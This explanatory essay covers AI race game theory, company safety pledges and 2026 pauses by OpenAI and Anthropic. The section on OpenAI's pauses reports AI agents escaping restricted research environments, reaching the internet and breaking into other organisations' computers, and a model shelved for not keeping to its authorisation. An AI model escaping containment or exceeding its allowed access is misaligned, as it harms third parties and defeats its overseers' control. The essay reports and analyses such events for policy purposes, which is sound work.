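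Friedman thinks infrastructure that is deliberately easy to destroy would tempt countries to strike first, especially during a false alarm. Nuclear powers can hide some of their weapons in submarines and retaliate after an attack, but a data center in Mongolia can't be moved or hidden.

The comparison is less damaging than it sounds. A nuclear first strike is tempting because it might destroy the weapons the other side would use to retaliate, but bombing data centers would leave those weapons intact. If China bombed America's data centers, the United States could still bomb China's, so going first would protect very little.

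1a3orn has a better version of the worry, which is that the two countries might not suffer equally. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's, China could gain by destroying the AI infrastructure of both, even if neither had cheated. An American president who saw this coming would refuse to sign. Cheating is also much harder to recognize than a missile launch, which radar can detect. Experts might disagree for days about whether a training run had broken the rules, and a country that wanted a pretext to attack could find one. Dividing the compute so that both countries would lose about the same amount might help, but the balance would shift as their economies changed.

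### How likely such a deal is

According to Friedman, members of the Plan A team individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Multiplying the first range by the remaining 52% gives roughly a 2% to 8% chance that governments make a deal and keep it for a decade. The team can still recommend Plan A if they think the alternatives are worse, but a 48% chance of failure makes the agreement a poor bet if Forethought is right about how dangerous a failure would be.

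Friedman would rather start small, with crisis hotlines, shared tests for catastrophic abilities, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. He treats Plan A as a distant possibility that such steps might lead to.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risk, expect an agreement to come more suddenly. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects that an AI accident will kill many people, perhaps by cutting off power for a month, and that Trump will then meet Xi and negotiate directly. Trump would need to be sure that China had paused, but Harris says the technology to confirm that isn't ready.

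## How great the danger must be before pausing pays

If it takes a frightening accident to bring Trump and Xi to a deal, as Jeremie Harris expects, it matters how frightened they would have to be. Several researchers have tried to work this out with formal models of the AI race. Most of these models give a level of danger above which a self-interested government does better to hold back. That threshold depends on numbers nobody can measure, so the models can't predict what any government will do, but they show which beliefs about the race lead to which choices.

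### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later ones build on. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

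A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams, and none of them knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But its AI is now more dangerous, and it wins one time in *n*, so it also loses ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

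*s* = µ/(*en*),

and every team settles at that level of safety, or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. So more rivals make the race more dangerous, and so does more enmity. The race is safer when µ is large, because skill then decides the winner and cutting corners gains little.

If each team knows its own skill but not the others', it takes precautions in proportion to that skill, so weak teams take few. If every team knows everyone's skill, the leader limits its safety to its lead divided by *e*, so it takes few precautions when a rival is close behind. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ = 2, meaning skill can make twice as much difference to a team's score as safety. The percentages are calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

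| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

One exception is a race between two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, where the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own skill level and 42% if both teams know both skill levels. Adding teams can also make the race slightly safer if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

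Today's developers are probably closest to the last column, since CAISI and Epoch AI publish estimates of how far apart the leading models are. Inspections under an agreement would tell each country even more about the other, which is a drawback only if the race goes on. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. They would rather reduce enmity, for example by sharing discoveries or merging teams into joint projects.

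The model can't show whether a pause would be worthwhile, because no team in it can decline to build. Even a team that chooses total safety finishes its AI if it is skilled enough.

### Why victory might not be worth having

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) do consider not building superintelligence. People who favor racing usually believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned most with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both beliefs are true, racing is a mistake.

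The first danger is war. A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has good reason to attack before that happens. According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could avoid this danger in only three ways:

1. China doesn't understand what superintelligence could do. But then China isn't racing to build it, and the United States has no race to win.
2. The United States keeps its project secret. This is unlikely to work, because the project would need huge data centers and a great deal of electricity.
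3. China expects to win and so sees no need to attack. But then the race must be very close, and the United States has no lead to spend on safety.

If China can steal the research by spying, the United States may never get far ahead, but if spying fails, China has more reason to use force.

The second danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat any army in the world could also defeat the army of the country that built it. The third danger is concentration of power. Whoever controlled such a system could use it to overpower Congress and the courts as easily as to defeat a foreign enemy, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

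For these reasons, Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their explanation.) If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is better when 10*p* > 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above one ninth (about 11%). Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

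Katzke and Futerman chose these numbers only to illustrate their argument, and the low threshold of 11% depends on them. A country that holds back alone gets 0, which is only slightly worse than the 1 it gets from a race. But they also write that a government would regard being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. If holding back alone were worth −10 and nothing else changed, a country would need to be 58% sure that its rival would also hold back.

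Another of their examples shows why a government that fears extinction might build superintelligence anyway. In it, the United States could build superintelligence now, with a 10% chance of losing control. If it waits, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, and the United States considers Chinese domination just as bad as extinction. Waiting is therefore twice as risky as building, so the United States builds. To change that decision, an agreement would only have to bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

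### When both countries are building anyway

Katzke and Futerman assume the danger is great enough to outweigh the prize. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) instead calculate how great the danger would have to be for pausing to be worthwhile.

In the model, two countries are developing AGI and one of them will get it first. Each chooses between a normal pace and a hurried one that puts less effort into reducing risks. The first country to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one hurries, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either hurries, both lose *c* because of the danger this creates.

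Suppose the other country keeps to the normal pace. By hurrying, a country raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to it, but it brings the cost *c* on everyone, itself included. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a trust dilemma when *c* is larger. For example, if coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and the slower country would still win 30% of the time, the left side is 0.2 × 60 = 12. Two countries can then sustain restraint if each thinks that hurrying would cost it more than 12.

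If one country is already hurrying, both will suffer the harm *c* whatever the other does, so hurrying too adds no harm and improves the other country's chances. In this model, no danger is great enough to make holding back alone worthwhile, because one hurried project is assumed to do as much harm as two. Abraham and colleagues note that the result could change if a second hurried project added to the danger. The result probably would change, since holding back alone would then make everyone somewhat safer.

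They also tried a version with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and both countries earn something from AI in the meantime. Each can threaten to hurry for good if the other does. Take the example above and set *c* at 4, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose also that in each round before AGI arrives, a country earns 1 more when both keep the normal pace than when both hurry, and 3 more when it alone hurries than when both do. (These numbers are only illustrations.)

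If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, there will be nine rounds without it on average. A country that keeps the deal avoids the loss of 4 and collects an extra 1 in each of those rounds, for a total of 13. A country that breaks it has a 10% chance of getting the 12 at once and a 90% chance of getting the extra 3, which averages 3.9, so keeping the deal is better. But if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, keeping the deal is worth 5 and breaking it is worth 7.5. The threat of later punishment is weaker because AGI may arrive before it can be carried out. If this is right, the two countries would find it easier to agree while AGI still seems far off.

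In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026), another RAND analyst, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Repeating the game increases their incentive to compete, as do sudden new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds existential and other widely shared risks. Repetition has different effects in the two RAND models, but shared danger helps cooperation in both.

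Neither country in the model can choose to pause. A country that keeps to the normal pace is still building AGI, and Abraham and colleagues assume this carries none of the extra danger. Their results are therefore more relevant to Plan A's slow, shared development than to the MIRI draft's halt.

### When a pause means that nobody builds

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the online forum LessWrong, describes a simple game in which pausing is a real option. If neither country builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one builds it safely, that country gains 1 and the other loses 1. If the builder loses control of it, both suffer doom, a catastrophe *k* times as bad as winning is good.

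Let *q* be the chance that the builder loses control. A country that builds while its rival holds back gets (1 − *q*) − *qk* on average, which is less than 0 when

*q* > 1/(1 + *k*).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, neither country wants to break a mutual pause once the risk is above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, a risk of just over 1% is enough. If the two are equal, the risk must exceed 50%. (Katja Grace's game gave 45% because building had a small cost.)

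*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that the logic of nuclear deterrence doesn't apply to AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and can retaliate if someone else uses theirs. But in his view, a country that secretly builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it has already won, so its rivals can't retaliate. The post quotes his conclusion that a pause makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", and answers that this is true only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than winning is good.

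In this game the 10% threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, because a country can't lose the race while its rival is holding back. It is only choosing between the present situation and a gamble on winning. But the rival might not really be holding back, and then how bad losing would be matters a great deal. Under the post's payoffs, a country does better to hold back only if its confidence that the rival is doing the same is greater than (1 − *q*)/*qk*. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good (*k* = 9), the country must be about 90% confident when the risk *q* is 11%, 44% confident when it is 20%, and 11% confident when it is 50%.

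A risk just above the threshold makes a pause possible in theory but very fragile, since a slight suspicion would be enough to end it. The post says little about how much confidence is needed, although it calls verification and assurance the hard part.

A reader raised the separate problem that the person deciding may value winning very highly. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure aging might see building it as the difference between dying and living almost forever, so for them *k* could be quite small. The post's author replied that heads of AI companies may well think this way but that people in government don't yet.

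### Putting numbers on a pause

Roussel and colleagues have developed a more detailed model, in a preprint that reviewers have not yet assessed. Two countries each choose to race or to pause. The model has five variables:

- *s* is the chance that a country which races, and wins, keeps control of its superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues set it at 0.85, so a racing winner has a 15% chance of catastrophe. A country that pauses is perfectly safe.
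- *W* is the winner's advantage. Winning safely is worth 1, and seeing the other country win safely is worth 1 − *W*. At *W* = 1 the winner takes everything.
- *C* is the cost of catastrophe, on the same scale. Catastrophe is worth −*C* to both countries.
- The capability gap, Δ, is how far one country leads the other.
- σ stands for technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less the result depends on who is ahead or who is racing.

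If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e ≈ 2.718, so equal rivals each have a 50% chance. A country that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^*B*, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ.

From these assumptions, Roussel and colleagues derive two thresholds for each country. Write *R* for its rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, pausing is better when

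*C* > [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *R* − 1.

If the rival races, pausing is better when

*C* > [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *R* − 1.

Roussel and colleagues plot these thresholds on graphs but don't give their values, so the numbers that follow are worked out from the formulas. Take two equal rivals with *s* = 0.85, *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. Then *B* = 0.15/0.1 = 1.5 and *R* = 0.5, and the thresholds are:

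- If the rival pauses, (1/0.15) × (1 − 0.223) × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.59.
- If the rival races, (0.85/0.15) × (4.482 − 1) × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 8.86.

Both countries therefore race if *C* is below 1.59, and both pause if it is above 8.86. Between those values they are in a trust dilemma, where each does best by copying the other.

Losing safely is worth 0 in this example, so *C* measures how much worse a catastrophe is than losing to the rival. At *C* = 1.59, the drop from losing to catastrophe is 1.59 times the drop from winning to losing. A government that considered Chinese domination as bad as extinction would have a *C* of 0 and would race. A government with a *C* of 10 would stop even if China carried on.

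How sure a country must be that its rival will pause also depends on *C*. At *C* = 2, a country gets 0.50 on average if both pause, 0.45 if it races alone, 0.13 if both race and −0.06 if it pauses alone. Pausing therefore gains it just 0.05 if its rival pauses and loses it 0.19 if its rival races, so it must be about 79% sure that the rival will pause. At *C* = 5 it needs to be only 20% sure, and at *C* = 8 only 3%. Greater danger makes an agreement easier to keep partly because a government can tolerate more doubt about its partner.

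The thresholds move a good deal when the other variables change.

| | Matching a rival's pause pays when *C* is above | Pausing while the rival races pays when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal rivals** | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| **Equal rivals, smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7)** | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| **Equal rivals, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2)** | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| **Leader, with a gap of 0.2** | 0 (it always pays) | 1.35 |
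| **Follower, with a gap of 0.2** | 3.56 | 16.38 |

A smaller prize makes pausing more attractive. So does more uncertainty, because hurrying is then less likely to decide who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas one of the two countries always gets it. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that a country runs all the risks of a race and gains nothing, which would be another reason to hold back.

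### A careful leader and a desperate follower

The last two rows of the table describe a race with a clear leader. With a gap of 0.2 and σ = 0.1, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. At *C* = 2, the leader pauses even if the follower races, because *C* is above the leader's threshold of 1.35. The follower still races, because its threshold for joining the pause is 3.56. Two equal countries with the same fear of catastrophe could both keep to a pause.

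When the leader pauses, racing is a reasonable gamble for the follower, because it has a 38% chance of winning, compared with 12% if it paused too. The chance of catastrophe is still lower than if both had raced, about 6% instead of 15%, because the leader usually wins and does so safely.

A clear lead can also make a mutual pause easier. Above *C* = 3.56, the leader would pause whatever the follower did, and the follower would then pause too. Neither has to trust the other, whereas two equals reach that point only above *C* = 8.86. So whether America's lead makes a mutual pause easier or harder depends on how much the two governments fear a catastrophe.

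The real gap is hard to place on this scale. A lead of seven months in released models and a much larger lead in compute might give the United States far better than even odds, or China might be able to catch up quickly. The model also implies that a confident leader should be quite willing to slow down alone. The United States is ahead and hasn't slowed down, which suggests that its leaders see less danger than the model assumes, expect to lose more by pausing, or don't feel far enough ahead.

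### A pause that can still win

Pausing is less of a disadvantage in this model than it would be in reality, because a country that pauses can still win the race. It beats an equally matched rival that keeps racing 18% of the time. With a gap of 0.2, a leader that pauses wins 62% of the time. If both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with perfect safety, so what Roussel and colleagues call a moratorium is closer to very careful development.

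To see how much this matters, suppose that a paused country builds nothing and that a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each country, halfway between winning and losing. With *s* = 0.85 and *W* = 1, a country that races alone is certain to win and gets 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Matching a pause is then better when 0.5 > 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so *C* must be above 2.33, compared with 1.59 in the original model.

The change is much larger for a country that pauses alone. It gets −0.15*C*, because its rival is certain to win and has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it races too, it gets 0.425 − 0.15*C*, which is higher at every value of *C*, so there is no longer a threshold (previously 8.86) above which pausing alone pays. To join a mutual pause at *C* = 5, a country would also have to be 52% sure that its rival would keep to it, instead of 20%.

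The adjusted model gives the same answer as the game on LessWrong and the RAND model, which is that holding back alone doesn't pay. But the two countries could still stop together, provided that *C* was above 2.33 and each had enough evidence that the other had stopped. (How much monitoring this would take is a separate question.)

Even if the race is a trust dilemma, both governments may keep racing, because mutual racing is stable in that game too. Katzke and Futerman think that rational governments could trust each other by showing that they are rational. But that isn't enough, because a rational government would still race if it expected its rival to.

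### Danger that governments don't see

Governments act on the danger they perceive, whatever the true danger is. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely, and a president might believe a very different number.

If rivals in the original model are equal and only the risk a government believes in changes, while the speed a country gains by racing stays the same, matching a rival's pause is better when *C* is above (0.388 / perceived risk) − 1. A government that believes the risk is 15% needs a *C* of 1.59, as before. At 5% it needs 6.77, and at 1% almost 38.

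The two governments may also disagree about the risk. Suppose *C* is 3 for both, but China puts the risk at 15% and the United States puts it at 5%. China would match an American pause, but the United States wouldn't match a Chinese one. The United States therefore races, and China races too because a 15% risk isn't high enough to make it pause alone. The less worried government's choice determines the outcome for both, and this would be so even if the true risk were 50%.

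Beliefs about what the winner would gain matter just as much. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would mean cutting short the government's usual procedures.

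New evidence could therefore change the race even if the two countries trusted each other no more than before. A test that convinced both governments of a serious danger could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, though Abraham and colleagues add that each government would need to know that the other was convinced too. Reassuring evidence would have the opposite effect, and if it was wrong, both countries would race into a danger they had stopped looking for. Roussel and colleagues believe that worry has been growing since 2023, but most of their evidence is about researchers and the public, and it is harder to establish what the two governments believe.

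### Countries are not single players

All the two-country models treat the United States and China as if each were a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the contests inside each country. An American president serves four-year terms and may care more about the next election than about a disaster that could come later. A leader might also gain personally from a race that harms the country, or lose office for agreeing to a beneficial pause.

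Abraham and colleagues also assume that governments guide what their companies do, but the American government mostly leaves frontier AI to several companies that are racing one another. A model with two players leaves out the extra danger from additional competitors. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when every team knew every other team's skill, going from two bitter rivals to five raised the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%.

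## Whether companies can slow down while rivals continue

Three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers there were worried about a race between AI companies. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that careful testing takes time, and that delays hurt a company more when it has rivals. Each company may therefore test less to keep up with the others, which makes all their systems more dangerous and puts none of them further ahead.

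Drug companies also gain by being first, yet they don't usually race to sell untested medicines. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe product very expensive for the company that sells it. AI companies face less of this pressure because customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, and a model may harm people who never bought it.

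Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make companies more likely to be careful together. Each corresponds to one term in a simple calculation. Suppose a company gets *a* if everyone is careful, *b* if it alone cuts corners, *c* if everyone cuts corners and *d* if it alone is careful. If it thinks the others will be careful with probability *p*, then being careful pays when

*p*(*a* − *b*) > (1 − *p*)(*c* − *d*).

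The five conditions are:

- High trust. The company expects the others to be careful, so *p* is high.
- Shared upside. Everyone gains a lot if everyone is careful, so *a* is high.
- Low advantage. Cutting corners alone gains little, so *b* is low.
- Shared downside. Everyone suffers if everyone cuts corners, so *c* is low.
- Low exposure. Being the only careful company costs little, so *d* is high.

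Companies could meet these conditions and still compete fiercely on everything except safety. Askell and colleagues also admit that following may have more advantages than being first, which would give companies less reason to cut corners on safety.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. It repeated the promise in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the promise meant Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

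Anthropic dropped the promise on February 24, 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic now lists the precautions it will take whatever its rivals do, and separately recommends stricter industry-wide precautions that it won't promise to follow alone.

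Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the danger under control, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, when a pause might be needed most. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly, taking only as much care as its lead allows.

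Besides competition, another reason for the change was that Anthropic's tests often couldn't show whether a model had become dangerous (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Some of the safeguards it had planned, such as protecting a model's weights from the most capable governments, might also be impossible for one company.

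Even so, the change is good evidence that competition can lead a company to abandon a promise. A company founded to be more careful than its rivals gave up its best-known commitment because of what those rivals might do, while acknowledging that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

The old policy did influence other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months of its publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He admits that this method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier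 Essay*, thezvi argues that this is a poor trade-off because Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and the practices are still far from good enough.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in 2026, mostly after AI agents got out of the restricted environments where developers were training or testing them. In some cases, the agents also broke into other organizations' computers.

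*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. For two weeks, the company stopped training the models it was preparing for release with reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. On September 3 it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, so the pause delayed its flagship model by a few weeks at most.

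The next pause was broader but shorter. On September 20, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and some escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used and tightened its network restrictions. It resumed training and internal use on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

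Outsiders have had only a partial view of these repairs. Earlier in the year, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's systems and found further weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

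In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They also complained that they were making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival companies followed comparable standards. They had paused even though, in Askell and colleagues' terms, they lacked trust and felt exposed.

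### Anthropic's delays

In August, Anthropic halted cybersecurity tests by outside groups and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier training environments. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had earlier held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the longest of the year's delays, though a company can keep working on its next model while it holds back a release.

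On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improves the model's alignment and the security of its weights. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety hasn't improved enough by January.

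Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The company is still doing smaller-scale research, which should recover some of the lost time.

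Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the company's account of the delay, because only Anthropic knew when pretraining was supposed to begin and only it will decide when starting is safe. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on October 26, as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its share sale. The blog's author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

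If the delay is real, Anthropic has done more than its own policy required. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is hardly a significant lead. Anthropic also had no proof that all its competitors were safe.

### What rivals did meanwhile

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. These releases show that Google carried on, but not that it sped up to take advantage of Anthropic's delay, because it must have trained at least some of the models before Anthropic disclosed the delay.

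Anthropic kept up a fast pace, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 two weeks after disclosing the delay. METR, which had access to the company's internal data and staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a year with six idle weeks would still produce about 77% more progress than a full year at the old speed.

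Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Less than a month after disclosing it to them, Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest share sale in history. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day. There seem to be no public figures on whether OpenAI or Anthropic lost customers by pausing. Chinese developers didn't visibly catch up between July and late November, though estimates of their lag are too rough to show the effect of a pause of a few weeks.

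These pauses show that a company can stop briefly despite competition, but they are weak evidence that it could stop for long. Six weeks is about a fifth of America's seven-month lead over China, and OpenAI's 11 days are about a twentieth.

A company also has selfish reasons to stop briefly after a security failure. Otherwise, thieves might steal its model, or organizations that its agents had attacked might sue it. Those reasons disappear once it has repaired the flaw, even if the problem of controlling more capable models remains. Because each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, the pauses didn't test whether rivals would keep a promise to one another.

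### Calls to slow down together

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

By June 2026, Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a promise the company would never have to keep because at least one rival would always refuse.

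Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that democratic governments and the industry manage the pace of development together, and that the United States try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to hosting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and has since begun working with them.

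Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would accept such evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) makes the Grok models, posted that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the direction. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period. But three days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

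On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The signatories are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for them. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors might help companies trust one another, but an audit doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

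Altman and Brockman's November proposal comes closer to a shared limit on development. They want the industry to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to require developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. They would set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. OpenAI will publish its perplexity results over time, even though they are commercially sensitive. That should help rivals see how fast OpenAI is moving, if they believe its figures.

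### Why an agreement might be illegal

A company can stop on its own without breaking antitrust law, but agreeing with its competitors to stop might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they condemn some kinds of agreement without considering any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause closely resembles an agreement to limit output, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

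A court that did weigh the deal's benefits might not count safety among them. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, since the harm could be catastrophic and would mostly fall on people outside the deal. But companies would still risk years of litigation and triple damages.

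The terms that would make a pause trustworthy also make it easier to prove that an agreement exists. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should stop working on it, and that other developers should stop working on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, but then none can rely on the others. Signing a formal agreement would let them rely on each other more, but it might break the law. Felstead thinks separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor would be easier to defend, though a court might still see these as a joint restriction.

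Nine days after Amodei's September essay, the Associated Press reported an antitrust lawsuit claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google coordinated to slow down AI, potentially harming their paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Existing antitrust exemptions, such as the one for joint research, offer only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

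Congress could create a new antitrust exemption, but *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for one a ruse. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption either, because a few large companies already dominate much of the industry and might use safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

### What a law could add

If Congress required the pause, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other. A law would also improve several of Askell and colleagues' conditions. Fines would reduce the gain from cutting corners, and inspections would give companies a reason to trust each other. The law would also bind companies that had never volunteered, so no American company would have to be careful alone.

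Amodei now wants a law that requires risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could block the training or release of models whose safeguards were too weak for their abilities.

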